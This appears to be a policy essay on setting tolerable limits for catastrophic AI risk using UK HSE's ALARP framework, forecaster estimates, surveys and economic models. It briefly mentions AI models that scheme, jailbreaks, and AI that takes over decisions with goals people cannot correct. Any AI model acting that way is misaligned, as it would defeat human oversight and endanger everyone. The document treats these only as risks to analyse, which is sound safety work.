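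HSE's checklist gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The explosion has a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000, and the plant will run for 25 years. HSE valued eliminating the risk at £9,283 in 2003 prices. It thought the company was unlikely to have to spend more than 10 times that value, so the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000.

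The value of a prevented death has risen since then. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts it at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. About three quarters of this is for the loss of life itself, and the rest is for financial costs such as lost output. As a rule of thumb, HSE's nuclear inspectors have used a disproportion factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

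The other inputs are harder to obtain for AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises recent work on AI safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) for concentrating on release. A full list of measures would also include earlier decisions, such as removing dangerous biological information from the training data or avoiding designs that make a model's reasoning harder to read.

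Developers can measure how some safeguards change a model's behaviour. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on a training method that reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. A model schemes when it covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. But nobody knows how much this training lowers the probability of a catastrophe, because a model that rarely schemes might still do so when the stakes are highest.

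Ziosi and colleagues think capability thresholds make safeguards harder to justify, because developers no longer connect the safeguards to specific accidents or harms. That connection is easier to make for a neural network with a single task. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) applies the test to opaque models in safety-critical engineering, where the risk is the expected harm from incorrect or misused outputs and analysts can compare models. A general-purpose AI system has too many uses for this kind of analysis.

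Experts have estimated the effect of some AI safeguards, but mostly for several at once. Saeri and colleagues asked about unspecified "cost-effective" efforts, which assumes part of what ALARP is meant to establish. They report that these efforts lowered average severity by 0.36 to 0.53 points on their five-point scale, but nobody can convert those points into lives. The disproportion factor expresses how much more a society values safety than money, so it isn't a question for forecasters.

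### What a small reduction is worth

Suppose a measure lowers the annual probability of an event that kills 800 million people by 1 in 10,000. On average, it saves 80,000 lives a year. At £2 million a life, a rounded version of HSE's figure, this benefit is worth £160 billion a year. With a disproportion factor of 10, the test would justify spending up to £1.6 trillion a year, about half of Britain's annual output. If the reduction is 1,000 times smaller, the measure saves 80 lives a year and the limit falls to £1.6 billion a year.

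| Reduction in annual probability | Expected lives saved a year | Value | Justified spending (factor of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 80,000 | £160 billion | £1.6 trillion |
| 1 in 10 million | 80 | £160 million | £1.6 billion |
| The whole risk, LEAP, slow progress, by 2030 | About 140,000 | £280 billion | £2.8 trillion |
| The whole risk, 2022 superforecasters, by 2030 | 10,000 | £20 billion | £200 billion |

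Using HSE's exact value would raise each amount by 13%, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the probabilities. The superforecasters put the total risk at about 1 in 80,000 a year, so by their estimate no measure could reduce it by 1 in 10,000.

The test's result depends on the difference between two small probabilities, the risk with a safety measure and the risk without it, and experts can't estimate that difference accurately enough. For example, LEAP's median expert gave a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2050 if progress is rapid. A measure that cut the annual probability by 1 in 10,000 would lower this to 4.77%, and one that cut it by 1 in 10 million would lower it to 4.9998%. Someone who answers in round numbers would say 5% with either measure or neither, although the test would justify spending £1.6 trillion a year on the first measure and £1.6 billion a year on the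 second.

HSE expects companies to allow for uncertainty, and notes in its checklist that some inputs may be wrong by a factor of three or more. With a disproportion factor of 10 and a possible threefold error, a cost 20 times the estimated benefit isn't a compelling reason to reject a measure, because the true ratio could be below 10. If an AI estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1,000, the developer would have to show that the cost was more than 10,000 times the estimated benefit. The smaller measure in the table could then cost up to £1.6 trillion a year before a developer had a compelling case against it. If a regulator applied HSE's advice literally, developers could rarely reject a measure because of its cost.

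The test is also hard to apply over long time horizons. HSE allows companies to discount future health benefits by up to 1.5% a year. At 1.5%, a death in 2100 would count about a third as much as one today. But HSE also tells inspectors to be cautious when the case against a measure depends on discounting over more than 50 years.

### Safeguards against an AI-assisted epidemic

The best estimates of what specific safeguards would achieve concern biological risk. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters about a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The participants estimated its probability in 2028 under various assumptions about AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the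 efficacy of safeguards* gives these medians for the experts:

| Assumption | Probability in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under these safeguards, AI companies would keep their models' weights private so that users couldn't remove protections, and would guard against jailbreaks, which are tricks that make a model ignore its rules. Major economies would also require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

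Together these measures reduce the probability from 1.25% to 0.4%, or by 0.85 percentage points. (The 1.5% comes from a different scenario.) If the epidemic kills 100,000 people, the reduction saves an average of 850 lives a year. That is worth £1.7 billion a year, or £17 billion when multiplied by a factor of 10. Screening DNA orders would almost certainly pass this test, since the whole market for synthetic DNA is worth only a few billion pounds a year.

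Keeping all frontier models private is harder to judge, because ALARP requires developers to assess the effect of each measure separately. Suppose the other safeguards alone would lower the probability to 0.5%. Keeping the weights private would then lower it by only another 0.1 percentage points, which justifies spending £2 billion a year. When safeguards overlap, the one a developer assesses last tends to look least worthwhile, so private weights might appear to achieve much more if the developer assessed them first.

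The estimates are unreliable. Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Forecasters then overestimated how well novices with AI would do at practical lab work. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Only 5.2% of those with access to AI completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster had predicted 27% for the AI group, and the median virologist 40%.

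The same 77 forecasters estimated the risk of an outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Their median was 0.3%, but the middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. For an outbreak that kills 100,000 people, the bottom of that range would justify spending £100 million a year to eliminate the risk, and the top would justify £20 billion. After forecasters saw the trial's results and each other's answers, the median fell to 0.2% and the range narrowed, which suggests that experiments can reduce the disagreement. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and forecasters said their median would rise to 0.7% if a repeat with newer models found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

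### If the severity is infinite

Feakins and colleagues write that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity "would appear to be infinite". Better estimates wouldn't solve this problem, but Feakins and colleagues think ALARP eases it, because a developer may choose to release a system once the cost of reducing the risk further is grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

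If the severity is infinite, ALARP makes the problem worse. The benefit of a measure is the reduction in probability multiplied by the severity, so even a reduction of one in a billion has an infinite benefit, and no finite cost can be disproportionate to that. The developer would have to take every measure with any chance of helping, including not building the system. It couldn't rank the measures either, because halving the risk and reducing it by a billionth would both be infinitely valuable. If a measure lowered the risk in one way and raised it in another, for example by giving a careless rival time to catch up, its net benefit would be infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

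ALARP works normally if the severity is finite. At £2 million each, the lives of 8 billion people are worth £16,000 trillion. Lowering the probability of extinction by one in a billion is then worth £16 million, and with a factor of 10, a developer could refuse to spend more than £160 million on it. But the finite value solves the problem here, and ALARP contributes nothing to the solution. Someone who considers extinction infinitely bad because it would prevent all future generations from existing would reject the £16,000 trillion figure and therefore the result.

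HSE's limits on individual risk avoid the infinity more simply. Nobody can die more than once, so a one in a billion yearly chance of extinction is a one in a billion yearly risk to each person, which is broadly acceptable. But this measure ignores whatever makes extinction worse than the same number of separate deaths.

Feakins and colleagues may have had a less mathematical use of ALARP in mind, since comparing an operator's precautions with good practice doesn't require a figure for the severity. That comparison works well for pressure vessels, but Feakins and colleagues themselves say that frontier AI lacks the settled standards needed to make it.

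*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) favours a precautionary approach. It cites the European Commission's view that deciding whether a regulation is proportionate "cannot be reduced to an economic cost-benefit analysis". It also argues that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle would justify regulating existential risk from AI without conclusive evidence. Sunstein still wants governments to choose the cheapest ways of reducing a risk. A regulator who followed him would have to compare how well different measures work, but wouldn't have to put a price on extinction. This would keep an infinite cost out of the calculation, but the regulator would still have to decide how much protection is enough.

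### Delay and lost benefits

Many AI safeguards take time, and developers may count the delay as a cost. Suppose a new model would earn £10 billion a year and a safety measure would delay it by six months. The developer might claim a cost of £5 billion. HSE's checklist allows this if the income is lost for good. If the income is only postponed, as when oil stays in the ground while engineers work on a platform (HSE's example), the developer may count little more than the interest. At 3.5% a year, the interest on £5 billion for six months is about £90 million.

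An AI model loses value faster than oil left in the ground, because a rival may release a better one while the developer waits. The developer could therefore fairly count much of the £5 billion as a cost of delay, but even the full amount might not justify refusing to wait. At that cost and with a factor of 10, the delay would be required if it lowered the probability of 800 million deaths by more than 1 in 3.2 million. With the smaller cost of £90 million, the threshold would be about 1 in 180 million. Expert panels could not reliably distinguish reductions this small from zero.

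A delay could also lead to deaths if AI would have helped researchers find new treatments sooner. HSE tells inspectors to count only the costs to the company, so a developer couldn't cite these deaths to argue against a delay. This rule is reasonable for a chemical plant, where a short shutdown rarely harms anyone else, but it is harder to defend for AI. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* accepts that society must balance safety against the benefits it would give up.

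If a six-month delay meant that 5,000 patients died, the delay would have to lower the probability of 800 million deaths by more than 1 in 160,000 to save lives overall. A factor of 10 would reduce this requirement to 1 in 1.6 million, but it seems wrong to use the factor here. Its purpose is to prevent companies from saving money by risking other people's lives, and in this case people could die whether or not the developer delays. Because it is easy to promise future cures, a developer who wanted to count the 5,000 deaths should need evidence for them at least as good as the evidence for the catastrophe.

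### Measures that depend on rivals

Some safeguards achieve little unless every developer adopts them. Suppose three companies could each spend £1 billion a year on protections that would together lower the annual probability of 800 million deaths by 1 in a million. If one company refuses, criminals use its model and the reduction is zero. Each company can say that its own £1 billion buys nothing unless the others also take part. Yet the three together would save an average of 800 lives a year, which justifies spending £16 billion a year, more than five times the £3 billion the protections cost.

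The solution is to apply the test to the whole industry and impose the measure on everyone. Participants in the biological risk study assessed DNA screening this way, as a legal requirement in major economies. A requirement in one country would achieve less, because a buyer could order from a supplier in another.

The choice of baseline can hide the same problem. Many developers assess only the risk their model adds to what is already available. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if the baseline includes models that competitors are expected to release, each company may behave recklessly because it expects the others to. Ziosi and colleagues add that total risk can rise undetected when the baseline keeps moving. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the baseline at a particular date.

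### The lack of good practice

The ALARP guidance in HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* is for unusual work, where good practice isn't yet established, and for sites with a risk of disaster. AI fits both descriptions. But HSE also says that a cost-benefit analysis cannot be the sole argument for an ALARP decision, and an AI developer may have few other arguments to offer.

The developers' own methods could become good practice. Feakins and colleagues note that companies already publish test results and descriptions of their safeguards, and they compare the companies' safety levels to the Safety Integrity Levels that engineers use to specify how reliable a protective system must be. A regulator could require every developer to adopt the strongest affordable safeguard that any competitor uses, without estimating any probabilities.

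This is the most practical version of ALARP for AI at present, but HSE's assumption that good practice balances cost and safety may not hold, because AI companies are competing to release models quickly and even the best of them may be doing too little. The rule would also give a company a reason not to introduce an expensive safeguard, unless it wanted to impose the same cost on its rivals.

### Who bears the risk

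When a company decides whether a safeguard is worth its cost, it weighs its own money against the risk to other people. HSE's rules of thumb partly correct for this, since the factor can reach 10 for the public but only 3 for workers, who at least earn wages from the hazard. The factor makes companies spend more on safety, but it doesn't compensate the people who bear the remaining risk. A farmer in a country where hardly anyone uses AI would face the same risk of extinction as an AI company's shareholders but have much less to gain.

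Taxes on AI companies could share the gains more widely, though money can't compensate anyone for extinction. The farmer's main protection in the British scheme would be the upper limit on individual risk, which applies no matter how much other people would benefit.

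## Setting a limit specific to AI from public preferences and cost-benefit models

HSE did not design its limits for AI, so a regulator might want a limit made for AI. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, regulators have set limits in three main ways. They have looked at the risks people accept in everyday life, copied the limits of other industries, or weighed a technology's harms against its benefits.

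We can infer how much risk people accept from their behaviour only if behaving differently would reduce the risk. A nervous driver can avoid a crash by staying at home, but someone who gives up chatbots faces the same chance of an AI catastrophe as before. The popularity of chatbots therefore doesn't show that the public accepts that chance. People also choose many everyday risks. In a 1969 paper, the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that people accept risks about a thousand times higher from activities they choose than from those that others impose on them.

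Copying another industry's risk limit works best if that industry provides a similar benefit. The American nuclear regulator compared nuclear power with coal, which also generates electricity, but no other industry provides a benefit similar to AI's. Shipping regulators allowed for different benefits by calculating aviation's benefit per death, measured by company revenue, and applying the same ratio to ships.

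A simple version of this method gives a very strict limit for AI. Airlines earn about $1 trillion a year, and their accidents kill about 150 people. An AI industry with the same revenue would be allowed an average of 150 deaths a year, equivalent to a 1 in 53 million yearly chance of killing all 8 billion people. Even if AI companies earned $100 trillion a year, nearly the output of the whole world economy, the limit would be about 1 in 530,000. But revenue excludes benefits that nobody pays for, such as fundamental scientific advances, and these may make up a large part of AI's value.

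### What Australians say they would accept

A regulator could also ask the public directly. The Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) questioned 933 Australians, and its technical report dates from November 2025 (University of Queensland, *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap*, 2026). *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026), an article for the university by the psychologist Michael Noetel, reports that 94% of respondents expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Eighty per cent would support a ten-year delay to advanced AI if it cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for a solution to climate change and 20 extra years of life.

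These answers imply very different limits. If "as safe as aviation" means 150 deaths a year on average, the limit for extinction is again 1 in 53 million a year. But if half the respondents would refuse a 1% risk, the other half would presumably accept it. If the catastrophe is extinction and the risk is spread over 75 years, 1% is about 1 in 7,500 a year, or 7,000 times the aviation-based limit. At least 44% of respondents must have given both answers, assuming everyone answered both questions. They may not know how rarely airliners crash, or they may accept more risk when a question mentions benefits.

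The half who refused turned down a good deal in terms of life expectancy. Someone with 40 years left to live would lose 0.4 years on average from a 1% risk of immediate death, but would gain almost 20 from the promised benefits. If that person only wanted to live as long as possible, they would accept a risk of up to 33%. People who refuse a 1% risk may not believe the benefits will come, or may care about what happens to everyone else.

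### Where "4,000 times" comes from

Noetel's article puts the risk from AI at no less than 4,000 times that of commercial flights according to expert forecasters, and 30,000 times according to AI experts. It compares the lower figure to five Dreamliners crashing every day. The article doesn't explain how these multiples were calculated, but it mentions estimates of 2% and 12% by 2100, which match the medians for superforecasters and AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament.

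The tournament's figures come close to reproducing the claim. The superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity, including 0.38% for extinction. If every catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly a tenth of 8 billion people, the average number of deaths is

0.0038 × 8 billion + 0.0175 × 800 million ≈ 44 million

Over 75 years, that is about 590,000 deaths a year, or 3,900 times as many as in aviation. The same calculation with the AI experts' 12% and 3% gives about 28,000 times as many. The 590,000 deaths a year are equivalent to about 1,600 a day, or five Dreamliners carrying 320 people each. This formula was found by trial and error, so the survey team may have used a different one, but it fits all three published figures fairly well.

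If the reconstruction is right, the multiple compares the average number of deaths each industry causes worldwide per year. The comparison is consistent, although it treats a small chance of extinction like a steady stream of separate deaths. It does not use the risk per flight, which the article gives as 1 in 30 million.

The comparison to boarding a plane, however, mixes risk per flight with risk per year. If flying were 4,000 times as dangerous as it is, each flight would carry a 1 in 7,500 chance of death. The AI risk in this calculation is 1 in 13,500 per person per year. One such flight would therefore be nearly twice as dangerous as living with AI for a year.

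The multiple is also smaller for people who fly. The world average includes billions of people who never board a plane, whereas someone who takes ten flights a year has a 1 in 3 million yearly chance of dying in a crash. The AI risk is about 220 times that. If the superforecasters are right, AI is much more dangerous than flying by all these measures. Yet its yearly risk of 1 in 13,500 is within HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, so a technology can kill 4,000 times as many people as airliners do and still be in the British ALARP region.

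### How much the wording matters

SARA asked some questions as forced choices, which show which way people lean but can make a mild preference look like a strong one. When asked whether the government should put managing risks or driving innovation first, 72% of respondents chose managing risks. In another Australian survey, Minderoo's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026), the most popular option was a balanced approach that keeps people safe and allows innovation. When respondents had to choose without that option, 69% preferred strict rules to minimal ones.

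The numbers in a question may have little effect on people's answers. In an American study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to save birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. On average, people offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Australians who support a ten-year delay to cut a risk from 5% to 0.5% might likewise support the same delay if it cut the risk only to 4%.

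Survey organisers can check this by giving different numbers to randomly chosen groups. If support for the delay is the same whatever the reduction, respondents are expressing general caution, and their answers can't be used to set a limit. The organisers could also vary the drawbacks they describe, for example by telling some respondents that a delay would postpone new medical treatments. SARA's results are good evidence that Australians want more caution than they expect from their government, but much weaker evidence for any particular limit.

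### Growth against the risk of extinction

In a 2024 paper, the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how long a society should use an AI that makes it richer but might destroy it. In his simplest model, consumption per person grows at a rate g while the AI runs, and the yearly risk of extinction is δ. Society can switch the AI off after T years and keep what it has gained. It chooses T to maximise

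e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

The first factor is the chance of surviving T years. The second is the utility of a year of life at the level of consumption society has reached by then. Extinction has a utility of zero.

Continuing to use AI is worthwhile as long as g, the yearly growth in consumption, is greater than δ × v, where δ is the yearly risk of extinction and v is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones takes v to be about 6 for Americans today. If AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, starting is worthwhile when the yearly risk is below 10% / 6, or about 1.7%. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. With the same growth and a yearly risk of 1%, they should stop when v reaches 10.

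How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls. Jones uses the standard formula

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

where the constant ū reflects the value of being alive. When γ is 1, a logarithm replaces the fraction and every doubling of consumption is equally valuable. When γ is 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the previous one. For 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the formulas give these results:

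| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2.4% |

So a society with a γ of 1 would accept a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer, while a society with a γ of 2 would stop before its consumption doubled. Economists estimate γ from choices people make near their present incomes, such as how much insurance to buy. Nobody has observed how people value money when they are 55 times richer than Americans are today.

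The formula also gives strange results at low incomes. If γ is 2, a person who consumes a fifth as much as the average American would value a year of life at only 0.4 years of consumption, and should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 25% in exchange for 10% growth. Few people would defend this result, which is a reason to distrust the formula at incomes far from those for which Jones chose his numbers.

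### The highest tolerable probability of doom

Jones treats the danger as something that passes once society stops using AI or survives its arrival. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also allow for an AI that seems safe at first and causes extinction later. They break the risk into four probabilities: that AI able to do all economically valuable work better than people arrives (p₁), that it takes over the main decisions (p₂), that its goals conflict with human flourishing (p₃), and that, if they don't conflict at first, nobody can correct them when they later need to change (p₄). Then

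p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 50%, p(doom) is 19%. If they are 100%, 80%, 10% and 10%, it is 15%. Growiec and Prettner offer these values only as illustrations, but they show a weakness in any limit on p(doom) alone, which leaves out the possible benefits. The risk is similar in both cases, but the chance that AI takes over and makes everyone rich is only 6% in the first and 65% in the second.

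To decide how much risk is worth taking, Growiec and Prettner imagine a benevolent planner who maximises

∫ e^(−ρt) u(C(t)) M(t) dt

Here C is consumption, ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, and M(t) is the probability that humanity is still alive at time t. They find that the planner would pay a lot to reduce the risk, and might prefer not to develop such an AI at all if the risk can't be eliminated. The planner accepts a large risk only if utility can grow without limit as people get richer, as it does when γ is 1. Even then, the planner would pay a lot to make the AI safer.

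A simplified calculation shows how this works. Let W₀ be the value of the integral without AI and W₁ its value with an AI that never goes wrong. A single, immediate risk of extinction p is just tolerable if (1 − p)W₁ = W₀, so the highest tolerable risk is

p* = 1 − W₀ / W₁

Suppose consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and 20% with it, the lower end of what Growiec and Prettner expect from the accumulation of computing power. A year of life is worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's model. The planner counts only people now alive and discounts their future by 2% a year, 1% for impatience and 1% for their annual death rate. In the last column, AI also halves that death rate.

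| γ | Tolerable risk, faster growth only | Tolerable risk, faster growth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 73% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.2% | 27% |

If γ is 2, growth would justify a risk of at most 7.1%, even if it made people infinitely rich instantly, because utility has an upper limit and Americans are already close to it. Longer lives raise the tolerable risk much more. Jones also found this, and explained that extra years of life are measured in the same units as the years that extinction would take away.

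The risk worth tolerating for faster growth also depends on the assumed growth rate. If AI raised growth only to 4% a year, that risk would fall to 12.5% for a γ of 1 and to 2.5% for a γ of 2. Growiec and Prettner think that growth of 20% or more would require AI to take over decisions from people, because human managers and politicians would be too slow. The planner who wants that growth must therefore accept the loss of control that creates most of the danger.

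### Bostrom's case for a high risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the argument about longer lives much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The condition is ageing and disease, which kill most of the roughly 170,000 people who die each day. He takes a "person-affecting" view, which here means counting only the interests of people already alive.

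In his simplest model, superintelligence raises people's average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. That figure follows if people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it:

1 − 40 / 1,400 ≈ 97%

A person whose yearly risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country would live about 1,400 years on average. Bostrom does not claim that the 97% risk from his simplest model is acceptable, because that model leaves out much of what people care about. His other models include discounting and the possibility that each extra year of life is worth less than the one before. Discounting alone, at 2% a year, reduces the 40 years to about 28 and the 1,400 years to about 48, which lowers the break-even risk to 43%.

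These break-even figures compare building superintelligence now with never building it, but a developer can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. About 0.75% of the people now alive die each year, so waiting another year saves lives overall if it raises the chance of a safe outcome by more than that proportion. At a 20% risk of extinction, a year's delay would have to reduce the risk by at least 0.6 percentage points. In many of the cases he models, Bostrom recommends developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before full use. The pause should be shorter if society gives extra weight to the worst off, such as people close to death.

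By this reasoning, the ten-year delay that 80% of Australians supported would be a mistake. It would reduce the risk by 4.5 percentage points, but about 7% of the people now alive would die during those ten years. The Australians were not promised lives of 1,400 years, and there is no evidence yet that superintelligence could provide them.

The mathematician Olle Häggström reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for rushing ahead, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Commenters on the forum LessWrong objected that ordinary people also care about their children and about the world continuing after them. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but considers it one part of a more plausible ethical theory.

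A private motive could have the same effect as this ethical view. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who want to survive should accept a higher risk. Safety research could then backfire. Suppose a company's leader will launch a system if the risk is below 20%, and the present risk is 30%. If a new technique halved the risk to 15%, the leader would launch immediately, even though waiting might have reduced the risk to 1%.

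### People who can't agree to the risk

Bostrom reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a 2003 paper that counted future people. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a 1% chance of extinction is an expected loss of ten million years, so it would be worth delaying a new technology by millions of years to remove that risk. Even if humanity would last only a million years, each year of delay would lose just a millionth of the future. Developers should then keep waiting until another year of research would lower the risk by less than about 1 in a million. On the person-affecting view, they could stop waiting once that yearly reduction fell to around 1 in 130.

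Counting future people doesn't always favour delay, because a safe superintelligence might remove other risks to humanity, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases. If those risks had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year (an invented figure), each year of waiting would lose a thousandth of the future instead of a millionth. The best time to proceed would then depend mostly on how dangerous the world is without AI.

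These calculations add up gains and losses across people, and someone who refuses the risk may object to that. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, however good the odds, and the patient in Bostrom's analogy is 8 billion people who disagree with one another. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that some regimes accept a risk only if the people affected consent, and that choosing any such condition reflects an ethical view that regulators rarely state.

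Age, as well as temperament, contributes to the disagreement. If AI would add 20 years to everyone's life, a person with 8 years left would live longer on average by accepting any risk of death up to 71%. For a 20-year-old with 60 years left, the break-even risk is 25%. A single limit can't suit both, and no one can ask people who have not been born what risk they would accept.

Requiring consent from everyone exposed to a risk would forbid almost everything, including driving, since drivers endanger pedestrians who never agreed to it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a weaker condition. Others may expose a person to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Pedestrians can accept traffic on these terms because ambulances and delivery vans serve them too. For AI, the condition would require developers to share the benefits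 with people who don't use their products or own their stock. It wouldn't set a numerical limit, but it could rule out a risk that every cost-benefit model allows.

### Fixed limits

Some scientists have proposed a limit without modelling the benefits. In a 2025 interview on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell settled on 1 in 100 million a year as a tolerable risk of extinction from AI. He chose it as a round figure between the risk of a meltdown at the best nuclear plants and the natural risk from giant asteroids. His limit is a hundred times stricter than HSE's boundary for broadly acceptable risks.

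The comparison with asteroids gives Russell's limit a sensible basis, because a technology that meets it would add little to a danger humanity has always faced. But the limit ignores AI's benefits, and a developer could hardly prove that its technology meets the limit, because safety arguments contain mistakes far more often than once in 100 million.

Russell's yearly limit is also easy to misapply. Dario Amodei's 25% estimate of a very bad outcome, for example, is 25 million times the limit, but the two aren't directly comparable because his estimate has no deadline. If the 25% referred to extinction over 75 years, the yearly risk would be about 380,000 times the limit, and over ten years it would be 2.9 million times the limit.

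### The limits on one annual scale

The table converts each total risk to an annual rate by spreading it over 75 years, and assumes that the catastrophe is extinction. The rows for the planner come from the simplified calculation above, and HSE's two boundaries are there for comparison.

| Basis for the limit | Total risk | Annual limit |
|---|---|---|
| Adrian Kent's proposal for collider experiments | | 1 in a million billion |
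| Russell's proposal | | 1 in 100 million |
| As many deaths on average as aviation (94% of SARA respondents) | | 1 in 53 million |
| HSE, broadly acceptable | | 1 in a million |
| HSE, upper limit for the public | | 1 in 10,000 |
| Risk that half of SARA respondents would refuse | 1% | 1 in 7,500 |
| Planner, γ = 3 | 2.2% | 1 in 3,400 |
| Jones's model, γ = 3 | 2.4% | 1 in 3,100 |
| Jones's model, γ = 2 | 4.4% | 1 in 1,700 |
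| Planner, γ = 2 | 5.9% | 1 in 1,200 |
| Planner, γ = 2, with longer lives | 30% | 1 in 210 |
| Jones's model, γ = 1 | 33% | 1 in 190 |
| Bostrom's break-even, discounted at 2% a year | 43% | 1 in 130 |
| Planner, γ = 1 | 56% | 1 in 90 |
| Bostrom's break-even, undiscounted | 97% | 1 in 21 |

All the limits that account for AI's benefits are looser than HSE's upper limit. The tournament superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 is within every one of them. The AI experts' 3% is within the limits for a γ of 2, but it exceeds those for a γ of 3 and the 1% risk that half of the Australians refused. Whether the experts' estimate is tolerable therefore depends on γ, which economists can measure only for much smaller changes in wealth. The aviation standard and the proposals by Russell and Kent do not account for AI's benefits, and even the superforecasters' estimate for 2030, 1 in 8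 million a year, exceeds all three limits.

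## Turning a risk limit into rules for AI developers

An AI developer can't check a model directly against a limit such as 1 in 10,000 a year before releasing it, because developers have test scores for their models but no probabilities of disaster. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* proposes that a regulator or company first set a risk threshold. Analysts would then build a causal model of how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm, and use it to find the level of ability at which the risk would pass the threshold. That level would become the capability threshold, which developers can test for.

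Suppose a regulator decides that AI may add at most $200 million a year to the losses from one kind of ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. Without AI, 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected losses are therefore $100 million a year. Experts estimate how much AI with a given level of hacking skill would increase the number of groups, the attempts per group, the success rate, and the loss per success.

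| AI's hacking skill | Increase in each of the four numbers | Expected yearly losses | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | $146 million | $46 million |
| Medium | 30% | $286 million | $186 million |
| High | 50% | $506 million | $406 million |

Only high skill raises the added losses above the $200 million limit, so high skill becomes the capability threshold. A developer whose AI model reaches that threshold must add safeguards before release, and the same causal model can show which safeguards would bring the added losses below the limit. Participants in the 2025 biological risk study have already made estimates of this kind for epidemics, giving separate probabilities for AI with and without certain laboratory skills.

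Most companies choose their capability thresholds by asking whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, and pay less attention to how likely the harm is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that this can make the thresholds too strict, because criminals may not get access to the model or society may improve its defences. This approach can also make the thresholds inconsistent, because a company that never estimates probabilities could unknowingly accept ten times as much risk from cyberattacks as from biological weapons.

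### Why the limit should inform decisions and not determine them

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* nevertheless advises against a rule that a developer must automatically stop whenever the estimated risk exceeds the limit, because the estimates are too unreliable. Nobody has a good understanding of how AI systems fail, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence on terrorists and weak points in infrastructure.

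Exceeding the limit could instead require a company to notify its board or a regulator, either of which might have the power to veto the release. It could also trigger extra tests by outsiders. A company might keep a capability threshold that looks too loose if it had good reasons to distrust the estimate or if the capability brought large benefits.

One argument for setting a limit in advance is that it stops companies from deciding afterwards that whatever risk they found is acceptable. A purely advisory limit loses much of this advantage, because a company that wants to release a model can usually find some reason to distrust an inconvenient estimate. One remedy would be to treat the limit like the Dutch guide value for hazardous installations, which authorities may depart from only if they give reasons. Another would be to let doubts about an estimate justify more caution but never less.

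### A risk model in steps

One of the first detailed models of this kind covers cybercrime. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each type, the expected yearly loss is

attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

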